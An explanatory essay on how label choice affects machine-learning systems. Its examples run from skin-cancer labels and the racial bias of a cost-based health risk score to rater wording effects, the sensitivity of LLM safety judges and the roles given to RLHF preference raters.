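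The case for using doctors' labels is strongest when a clinic wants software to reproduce its own triage. A dermatology service might receive more photographs than its staff can review and want them sorted in the order its dermatologists would choose. The doctors' judgement is then what the software should learn, and a network trained on biopsies would imitate it poorly. But the developer would have to ask the doctors the right question. Hekler's dermatologists chose between melanoma and mole, which is different from deciding whether to remove a lesion. In the German study, dermatologists removed many lesions as a precaution, even though they thought these were probably not melanoma, and the panel diagnosed melanoma in 35 of them. Training a network on those doctors' diagnoses instead of their decisions would have taught it to call these 35 lesions harmless rather than send them for biopsy.

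The ideal label for deciding whom to treat is what would happen to the patient without treatment, because it is the only one of the three that separates dangerous cancers from harmless ones. It is also the hardest to obtain, because follow-up takes years and nobody can find out whether a removed melanoma would have spread. If the patient is healthy ten years after surgery, the surgery may have saved their life or made no difference. A developer who labels such patients "no harm" would train the classifier to classify melanomas as harmless even when surgery stopped them from spreading.

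## What goes wrong when a convenient measure stands in for the real target?

Developers who want to predict which patients need care usually train on something a hospital or insurer already records, often the amount spent on each patient's care. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients. Industry estimates suggest that such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

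Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can rarely see inside commercial software, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the label it was trained to predict. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not race, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. The health system treated this prediction as a score for medical need. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

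### The same score, but sicker patients

The researchers used records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

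The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how this affected selection. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

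An algorithm retrained on a better label would probably fall well short of 46.5%. The simulation uses patients' actual conditions during the year, which nobody knows when choosing whom to enrol. It also never replaces a White patient with a sicker White patient. The figure is better read as a measure of how badly the score sorted patients near the threshold than as a forecast.

### Why the score passed one test and failed another

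The score looked fair when the researchers checked it against cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995. A developer who tested for racial bias using cost, the training label, would have found almost none.

Both results are correct, because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient is therefore likely to be sicker than a White patient with the same expected cost. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, since the algorithm already predicted it about equally well for both groups.

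Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle with transport or time off work, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

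All of this can happen even when every entry in the billing records is correct. Cost, like sitting height, was measured accurately but was the wrong thing to measure. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that data alone can't reveal this kind of bias, which helps explain why *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) calls bias from proxies harder to detect than other kinds.

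### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, using the same patients, inputs and method but different labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. For each model, they calculated what share of the test group's costs and illness the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for.

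| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This table also compares the models across definitions, and as with the skin-cancer networks, each model did best on the label it was trained on. The researchers describe the models' performance as broadly similar, which somewhat understates the differences, since the model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of those conditions than the cost model did. But the largest change was in who was selected. The Black share of the top group nearly doubled, even though each of the three labels is a reasonable guide to who might benefit from extra care.

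Doctors made the final decision for most of the patients the algorithm flagged, but they did little to correct its mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a larger dataset of 3,695,943 patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

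That is good evidence that changing a label can fix a problem that leaving race out of the inputs did not. It is weaker evidence that the new label was the right one, because the researchers used chronic conditions to measure the improvement, and the new label already took health into account. The programme is supposed to help the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. But someone with four well-controlled conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with one uncontrolled condition.

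A count of conditions also depends on which ones doctors have diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimated the risk for every racial group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when it was checked against a standard that also counted blood tests. If doctors miss other conditions in the same way, the true gap is larger than the one between 4.8 and 3.8.

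### When the patient's report is the better label

Cost was a poor label for health need even though it is objective. In a study of knee pain, however, a subjective label improved on an expert's measurement. Doctors use X-rays to grade the severity of knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers had tended to attribute this to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

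Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who also co-wrote the study of health costs, worked with three other researchers to test another explanation: that Black patients' knees might have painful damage that the grade did not capture. This was plausible because researchers had developed the scale decades earlier in white British populations.

The team trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, mainly to predict how much pain the patient reported in the X-rayed knee, on a scale from 0 to 100. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray, to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image. The team then tested it on 1,295 other patients. Among these, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than everyone else's. The team wanted to know how much of that gap would remain between patients whose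 knees looked equally bad.

| Measure of severity held constant | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction of pain | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's score explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did, and about twice as much of the gap between lower-income and higher-income patients.

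A patient's report of pain depends on many things besides the knee, including mood, stress and how the person uses the pain scale. The network's only input was the X-ray, so influences that left no trace in the image acted like the random errors described earlier and largely averaged out. The network learned the part of the reported pain that could be predicted from the image. A radiologist's grade has the opposite problem, because it omits anything the designers of the grading scale did not include, and collecting more grades will not recover it.

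The grade isn't especially objective either. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* reports that reliability between readers ranged from 0.56 to 0.80 across studies, where 1 is perfect. When the same reader graded an image twice, reliability ranged from 0.26 to 0.88.

The study compared a network trained to predict pain with human radiologists, so the label was not the only difference. But the team also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades. Its predictions closely matched those grades, so they would presumably have explained about as little of the gap.

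A more serious worry is that the network might have learned to recognise Black patients from their X-rays and predicted more pain for them. The researchers found that its score still predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. The network had therefore learned more than race, although recognising race could still account for some of the 43%. The network also explained more of the racial gap when its training data included Black patients. Without them, it explained only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included them.

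Even the better label left most of the gap unexplained. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Patients' reports were the better label because the researchers wanted to explain pain. A surgeon who wanted to know how much cartilage a knee had lost would still do better with a measurement of the cartilage. In a simulation that offered knee replacements to people with severe pain and severe damage, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The study could not establish whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

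### Arrests as a label for crime

Rearrest is a harder case, because nobody has a better label to compare it with. Courts in the United States use risk scores to judge whether a defendant will offend again, but developers train these scores on later arrests because, as *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) notes, not all offences are observed. Members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police often have to go looking for. Some researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that reasoning on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black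 offender, so arrests missed a larger share of the crimes by Black offenders, the opposite of the bias in drug and traffic arrests. Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of those assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. Arrest rates also varied by crime, from about a quarter of rapes to roughly 70% of murders, so a model trained on arrests would badly underestimate how often some sex offenders reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that anyone could correct the label from these data alone, which leave out unreported crimes.

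### When is a proxy good enough?

Proxies have advantages. Insurers already hold cost data, so the labels cost little to obtain. Cost data are also complete, whereas biopsies exist only for the moles that worried a doctor. An auditor can check a cost against a bill, but would find it much harder to check a nurse's impression of how much help a patient needs. Sicker patients also cost more on average. Developers of language models have similar reasons for using thumbs-up clicks as a proxy for the quality of a reply, or software tests as a proxy for good code.

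Sometimes the supposed proxy is the real target. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that some developers explicitly want to find patients who will be expensive, to reduce spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer, because care management programmes are partly meant to save money. For an insurer setting next year's budget, the model trained on total cost is the best of the three models in their experiment.

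A proxy's correlation with the real target is the weakest part of the case for using it, though defenders often rely on it. Suppose 100 patients are competing for 20 places in a programme. Eighty belong to group A and 20 to group B, and each group is spread evenly over levels of need from 1 to 10. Patients in group A cost $1,000 a year for each level of need. Patients in group B have more trouble getting appointments, so they cost only $700 for each level. Across all 100 patients, the correlation between need and cost is 0.96, where 1 would be perfect.

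| Patients ranked by | Places for group A | Places for group B | Average need of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 16 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Cost | 20 | 0 | 9.2 |

Group B gets no places when patients are selected by cost, because its sickest patients cost $7,000, less than group A's patients at level 8. The average need of the selected patients hardly falls, so a developer looking only at overall performance would see little wrong. If cost had differed from need by random amounts unrelated to group, group B would have received about a fifth of the places on average, even with the same correlation between cost and need.

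Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a condition under which a proxy is safe. Suppose the proxy equals the target plus an error, and the error is unrelated to any of the model's inputs. Then

best prediction of the proxy = best prediction of the target + average error

When a proxy's average error is the same for everyone, it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A weaker condition is also enough to preserve the ranking, namely that the expected proxy rises with the expected target in the same way for everyone the model can tell apart.

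Giving a model more information can therefore make its selections worse. In the example, a model given only each patient's level of need would predict $940 per level for everyone, the average over both groups, and would select the right 20 people. If it were also given last year's costs, it could infer who belonged to group B. Its cost predictions would become perfect, and group B would lose its four places.

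Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found this pattern in a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

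Removing inputs is useful when a developer can't change the label, but deciding which ones to remove takes some knowledge of the true target. Arrest records miss some offences, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it varied between heavily policed areas and others. Removing area as an input improved the model's predictions under some assumptions and worsened them under others, and arrest records can't show which assumption is true.

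Health need is easier, because a developer can obtain a better label for at least some patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend doing this even when the sample is too small to train on. The developer should then compare people from different groups who have the same proxy value, instead of calculating one correlation for everybody. In the invented example, examining the ten patients who cost $7,000 would be enough, because the eight from group A have a need of 7 and the two from group B have a need of 10.

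## Does the wording of the question change the label?

In the medical examples, competing labels came from different sources, such as a dermatologist and a pathologist. Labels can also differ when similar raters answer different questions about the same item. Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs, and a developer wants software that checks photographs of tenants' pets. The developer could ask raters whether each dog is large and count every "yes" as a violation, or show raters the ban and ask whether the dog breaks it. Logically, both questions should get the same answer.

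Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether they do. They wrote four rules, each of which banned three features.

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing | Shows a lot of skin; has text or images on it; includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High in sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
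| Dogs in flats | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, gender, religion or similar; threatening; obscene |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 raters labelled each item in each condition. In the feature condition, raters said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers recorded a violation whenever a rater answered yes for at least one feature. In the rule condition, raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

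The feature condition produced more violations in all four settings. On average, the share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in that condition for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The difference between the conditions was statistically significant for 3.5% of comments, the lowest share, and 37.8% of meals, the highest. Among contentious items, those with at least 20% disagreement in the feature labels, the highest share was 63.3%, also for meals.

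Part of the gap could arise because the feature condition gives each rater three chances to record a violation. If raters independently mismarked each feature on 5% of harmless items, 14% of harmless items would count as violations. But for 11 of the 12 features, raters in the rule condition were also less likely to mark the feature itself, which the extra chances can't explain.

### What the two kinds of label did to classifiers

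Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on new items against the labels from the rule condition. In every setting, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that raters had not judged to break the rule. Training on feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data.

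The loss was smaller than these comparisons suggest, because classifiers can often tolerate a lot of random noise. For comments, switching from feature labels to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger language model improved it by 2.1%. This comparison is uncertain because results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and the gain from rule labels was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

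The tests also used the rule labels as the correct answers. In Hekler's skin-cancer study, each network did best on the kind of label it had trained on, and the same would probably happen here if someone tested the classifiers against feature labels. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't substitute one kind of label for the other, but not that feature labels are worse.

### Why would raters answer differently?

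The labels may have differed because raters in the feature condition lacked context. Someone might call a spaniel small in a park but large in a studio flat. The researchers therefore gave a third group the feature questions along with their purpose, such as finding dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". This group's labels still differed significantly from the rule labels in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the context made no significant difference to the feature labels. For comments, it increased the share of items with different feature and rule labels from about 4% to 10%.

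The researchers also tried asking whether an item complied with the rule rather than violated it, and asking about the features before the verdict rather than after. Neither change made a significant difference, although these checks used only a subsample of the items and could have missed a small effect. The vagueness of words like "large" explains why raters disagree, but it doesn't by itself explain why fewer of them call a dog large when a rule is at stake.

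Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters weigh mistakes differently in the two conditions. Wrongly calling a dog large is just a bad description, while wrongly saying that it breaks the rule could harm its owner. By the threshold formula from the first section, a rater who thinks both mistakes are equally bad should say yes when more than 50% sure, but one who thinks a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation should say yes only when more than 75% sure. So someone who is 65% sure that a dog is large would call it large, but say that it doesn't break a ban on large dogs.

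This would explain why close calls so often went in the accused's favour. But it remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure how serious raters considered each mistake. It could be tested directly by telling some raters that a violation leads to a reminder and others that it leads to eviction. If the hypothesis is right, the second group should report fewer violations.

### Which answer is correct?

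Rule labels are the natural target for software that is supposed to reproduce people's judgements about a rule, and Balagopalan and colleagues lean towards this view. But they leave open whether it is better to establish the facts and then apply the rule, or to reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that courts don't usually make juries report their factual findings before giving a verdict.

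The landlord who banned large dogs might see the raters' leniency as a failure to apply the ban. A tenant would say that nobody should lose a home over a dog that is only arguably large. They disagree about who should lose out in doubtful cases, so more careful raters wouldn't settle this.

If raters do make allowance for false accusations, the rule labels already reflect their view of how bad a false accusation is. A developer who trains on those labels and then sets a high threshold to protect tenants counts the same harm twice. Feature labels leave more of that decision to the developer, who can make it openly when choosing the threshold. They are also easier to reuse, since a landlord who stops caring about grooming can drop that feature without hiring new raters. But they leave out anything else that raters would have considered when applying the rule as a whole.

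The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The rules were invented, and no real tenant or pupil faced any consequences. All the raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers living in the United States or Canada. The researchers also selected items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so ordinary photographs would probably produce fewer disputes. The share of items with a significant difference was smallest for comments, the setting most like online content moderation.

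### Raters' own beliefs or one policy

Developers also have to decide whether they want raters' own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) describe two options. Developers can ask raters for their own beliefs, and disagreement is then useful information about how people differ. They can also train raters to apply one policy whether or not they agree with it, and disagreement then means that someone made a mistake or the policy is unclear. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that most datasets do neither consistently, so their labels are neither a good survey of opinion nor a reliable application of a policy.

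Röttger and colleagues divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets. They chose tweets on which three earlier raters had split two to one.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
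| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

The short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, produced no more agreement than asking raters for their personal opinions. A developer who gives raters a sentence or two of definition may therefore believe that the raters are applying a policy when they are mostly giving their own views. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but that doesn't make the labels correct, since raters told to call every post with a hashtag hateful would also agree almost perfectly.

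Röttger distinguishes between asking raters to apply their own standard and asking them to apply the developer's, while Balagopalan distinguishes between asking raters to report a feature and asking them to decide whether someone broke a rule. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because both papers use "descriptive", Röttger's for raters' own beliefs and Balagopalan's for reports of features. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that both of Röttger's approaches ask about features, since raters say only whether a post is hateful. This seems doubtful for raters given detailed guidelines, because saying that a post "meets the criteria for hate speech" is close to deciding that it broke a rule.

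### One comment, three questions

Both distinctions matter for classifiers that detect harmful content. Suppose someone posts this on a football forum: "She missed two clear penalties. Maybe women should stick to refereeing women's matches." Three groups of 20 raters might answer as follows. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the second and third rows is in the direction Balagopalan and colleagues found.

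| Question | Raters who say yes | Ideal output of a classifier trained on such labels |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this comment is hateful? | 8 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Does this comment say something negative about gender? | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
| The forum bans negative comments about gender. Does this comment break the rule? | 12 of 20 | 0.60 |

Some raters find the comment rude but not hateful. Most of them see that it says something negative about women as referees, but some hesitate to have it removed. If the forum removes everything above 0.5, the comment stays up under the first definition and comes down under the other two. If the threshold is 0.7, it comes down only under the second.

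The third question still leaves much to the raters' judgement, because it doesn't define "negative". With detailed guidelines, nearly all 20 raters would probably say yes if the guidelines banned any suggestion that a group is less competent, and no if they allowed opinions about who should do a job. Agreement would be high in both cases, but the classifiers would learn opposite answers.

A researcher who wants to know how many users would find the comment hateful should ask the first question. A company enforcing a content policy needs something like the third, with guidelines detailed enough to cover cases like this one. The second question is useful to a company that expects its policy to change, as long as it doesn't treat every "yes" as proof of a violation.

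Even a seemingly small change in wording, such as whose reaction the question asks about, can affect the labels. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 raters how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful other people would find them. Raters in every demographic group gave higher ratings for other people. A classifier trained on answers to the second question is more cautious, but it learns raters' guesses about other people. Röttger's first group was told to ignore what others might think, so its labels would be a poor substitute for those answers.

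### When only the layout changes

Labels can shift with the layout of the task even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 raters the same definitions and randomly assigned them to five layouts of a task for labelling 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Some raters answered both questions on one screen, while others answered them on separate screens or finished one question for all their tweets before starting the other. Depending on the layout, raters labelled tweets as offensive 51.6% to 59.0% of the time and as hate speech 26.8% to 33.5% of the time. Both rates were lowest when the two questions shared a screen.

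Kern and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on the labels from every layout. Performance differed between layouts, but unlike the skin-cancer networks, these classifiers did no better on labels from the layout they had trained on than on labels from the others.

A likely reason is that the layouts changed how readily raters said yes, but not their idea of hate speech. Each layout also had only three raters per tweet, so many of the differences between labels were due to chance. The classifiers seem to have averaged out some of this chance variation. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.48 and 0.60 for the majority hate speech labels from different layouts, and between 0.75 and 0.84 for the predictions of classifiers trained on data from those layouts.

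### Do language models used as judges shift too?

Developers now often use a language model in place of human raters. The model reads a response and a written policy, then labels the response safe or unsafe. Developers may use these labels in a safety test or to train another model. The model doesn't tire as human raters do, but the wording of its instructions can still change its labels.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy in ways that three people agreed had preserved its meaning, then gave the original and reworded versions to models judging the behaviour of AI agents. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, beyond the rate at which they changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Restructuring the sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts. With GPT-5.6-sol,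 the most capable model they tested, rewording changed no more verdicts than repeating the prompt did.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. For each of the models that rewording clearly affected, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did. This suggests that the models can tell a change of wording from a change of meaning, although Weng and colleagues conclude that they cannot. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) similarly reports that changes to the system prompt and the rating scale shifted models' judgements about rule violations, but that those judgements still followed the text and purpose of the rules.

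*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found larger effects. Zhang wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each one to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Some prompts asked the judge to assess each claim separately or to act as an expert, but most of the variation remained among prompts that differed only in phrasing.

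Much of this variation came from copyright requests, for which the share of harmful verdicts varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. For each of the other categories, it varied by 5.4 points or less. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall result by about ten points. The shared definition gave the judge the least help with these requests, because it covered "specific, actionable information" that enables harm, which fits instructions for making a weapon much better than a paraphrased passage from a novel. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate.

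The strongest evidence that wording often matters little comes from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), in which ten models rated sentences for sentiment and toxicity using four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, a model's average rating typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. Toxicity ratings were more sensitive to these choices than sentiment ratings were. Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average discrepancy for toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points. When given a scale from −3 to 3, models rated sentences 0.31 points more toxic than people did, on average.

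This doesn't contradict Zhang's result. A shift of a fraction of a point barely affects an average rating, but if a developer turns ratings into "allowed" and "forbidden", many items may be close enough to the cutoff for that shift to change their label. The same study also had models check whether answers to difficult questions were correct. They were right 96.5% of the time, and prompt design rarely changed that. But detailed prompts reduced the share of mistakes in which a model accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. For someone using those verdicts to reward another model, it matters whether the remaining mistakes accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

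The effect of adding detail to a definition varies, however. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) gave three small language models definitions of hate speech that differed in detail. The longer definitions sometimes helped a model catch hate speech it had missed and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms.

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, come closer to Balagopalan's comparison. They showed six models pairs of equally qualified people who differed only in characteristics such as race, gender or age, and asked either who was likely to get the better outcome or who should get it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally an average of 55 percentage points more often when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5's rate of equal treatment barely differed between the questions, even after the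 researchers removed an instruction to pick one person. Here the two questions can have different correct answers, because a prediction may have to reflect discrimination that a decision should avoid. A developer who uses one question to collect labels for the other will therefore get different errors from different models. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing one word shifted a model's average by as much as 46 points.

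A developer can't find these problems by testing the wording on people first. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets that Kern's raters had seen. They kept the definitions fixed but changed whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together, how many tweets it received at once, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model usually labelled tweets consistently when the researchers repeated a set-up, but across all models and set-ups, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

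Much of that range came from differences between models, but the set-up mattered too. Across comparable set-ups, the standard deviation in the share of tweets labelled as hate speech was 5.1 percentage points for the models and 2.7 for people. When they labelled both categories together, people were about 6 points less likely to call a tweet offensive, while the models were almost 3 points more likely to. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels, so it is unclear whether a classifier would learn the differences or whether they would largely average out, as they seem to have done for Kern's raters.

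## Whose judgement are preference raters asked to give?

Röttger's raters either gave their own opinions or applied somebody else's policy. A developer who collects opinions still has to decide how much they count. Suppose most raters prefer the reply the developer thinks is worse. The developer could dismiss their choice as a mistake, treat it as a reason to reconsider, or accept it because the raters were entitled to decide. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that each reaction implies a different role for raters, and that developers rarely say which role they intend.

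### Three jobs for a rater

Raters may be asked to judge replies as a chatbot's designers would. The designers can't judge tens of thousands of replies themselves, so they hire others to do it. Designers can freely overrule these raters, because the ratings are meant to capture the designers' own view.

Raters may instead supply evidence about something the designers don't know. This could be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers should then take surprising answers seriously.

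Finally, raters may have the authority to decide. Designers then follow the raters' decision because of who the raters are, whether or not it is likely to be correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A single crowdworker lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could have it if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the designers had agreed to follow its decisions.

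Each job has consequences for how a developer should run the project.

| Raters' job | Who should rate | Example question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Usually one verdict |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement between raters | Usually one verdict |
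| Give evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | The share who say yes |
| Decide with authority | A random or representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Not by agreement or designers' labels | A fair rule, such as a majority vote |

Suppose seven out of ten raters call a joke offensive, but the designers disagree. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the correct label is "not offensive" and seven raters need retraining. If they are giving evidence about community opinion, the label is 0.7. If they have authority to decide by majority vote, the label is "offensive". The same ten answers would therefore train a classifier to output 0, 0.7 or 1 for this joke, depending on the raters' role.

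A majority vote makes sense for facts because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. For the joke, a larger panel would give a more precise estimate of the community's 70%, but it wouldn't move that figure towards 100%.

### How three early projects chose their raters

Three papers from 2022 show how differently developers approached these decisions, though the companies' practices may have changed considerably since. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues, describes a preference dataset from Anthropic. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, by Glaese,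 McAleese and colleagues, describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's dataset | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | US crowdworkers and freelancers, about 20 of whom supplied most of the early data | UK residents with English as a first language and at least an undergraduate degree |
| Main test for raters | Agreement with the researchers | Varied, sophisticated conversations | Comprehension questions with answers set by the researchers |
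| What they judged | Which outputs were best | Which reply was more helpful and honest or, in a separate task, more harmful | Which reply was best and, in a separate task, whether the chatbot broke a given rule |
| Reported agreement on preferences | 73% between raters | 63% between raters and researchers | 67% between raters |

(The agreement rates come from different tasks, so they don't show which project had the better raters.)

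Coyne classes InstructGPT as an extension of its designers' judgement. Its designers, Ouyang and colleagues, likewise write that "We are aligning to our preferences", since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. They also ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text, then compared candidate raters' answers with their own. They aimed for at least 75% agreement but did not apply the cutoff strictly.

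This screening didn't produce an unusually uniform group. A second set of raters, whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed with each other 77% of the time. Most training comparisons had only one rater, so only the reward model combined conflicting answers, which it did implicitly by learning from different raters' choices on similar pairs.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked for raters who wrote well and held interesting conversations, on the theory that they would also be good judges. They did not remove raters who disagreed with the researchers. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne reads this as a search for independent evidence, which seems right, although the group of raters was small.

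He also puts Sparrow under evidence, because whether a chatbot has broken a rule sounds like a factual question. But Sparrow's checks on raters fit the designers' row of his table better. Raters first practised on five to ten examples that the researchers wrote, and saw the researchers' answer and explanation after each one. Glaese and colleagues then used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. A rater who understood a rule differently from the researchers would have learned to apply the researchers' reading or had their data excluded.

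### The value choices in the instructions

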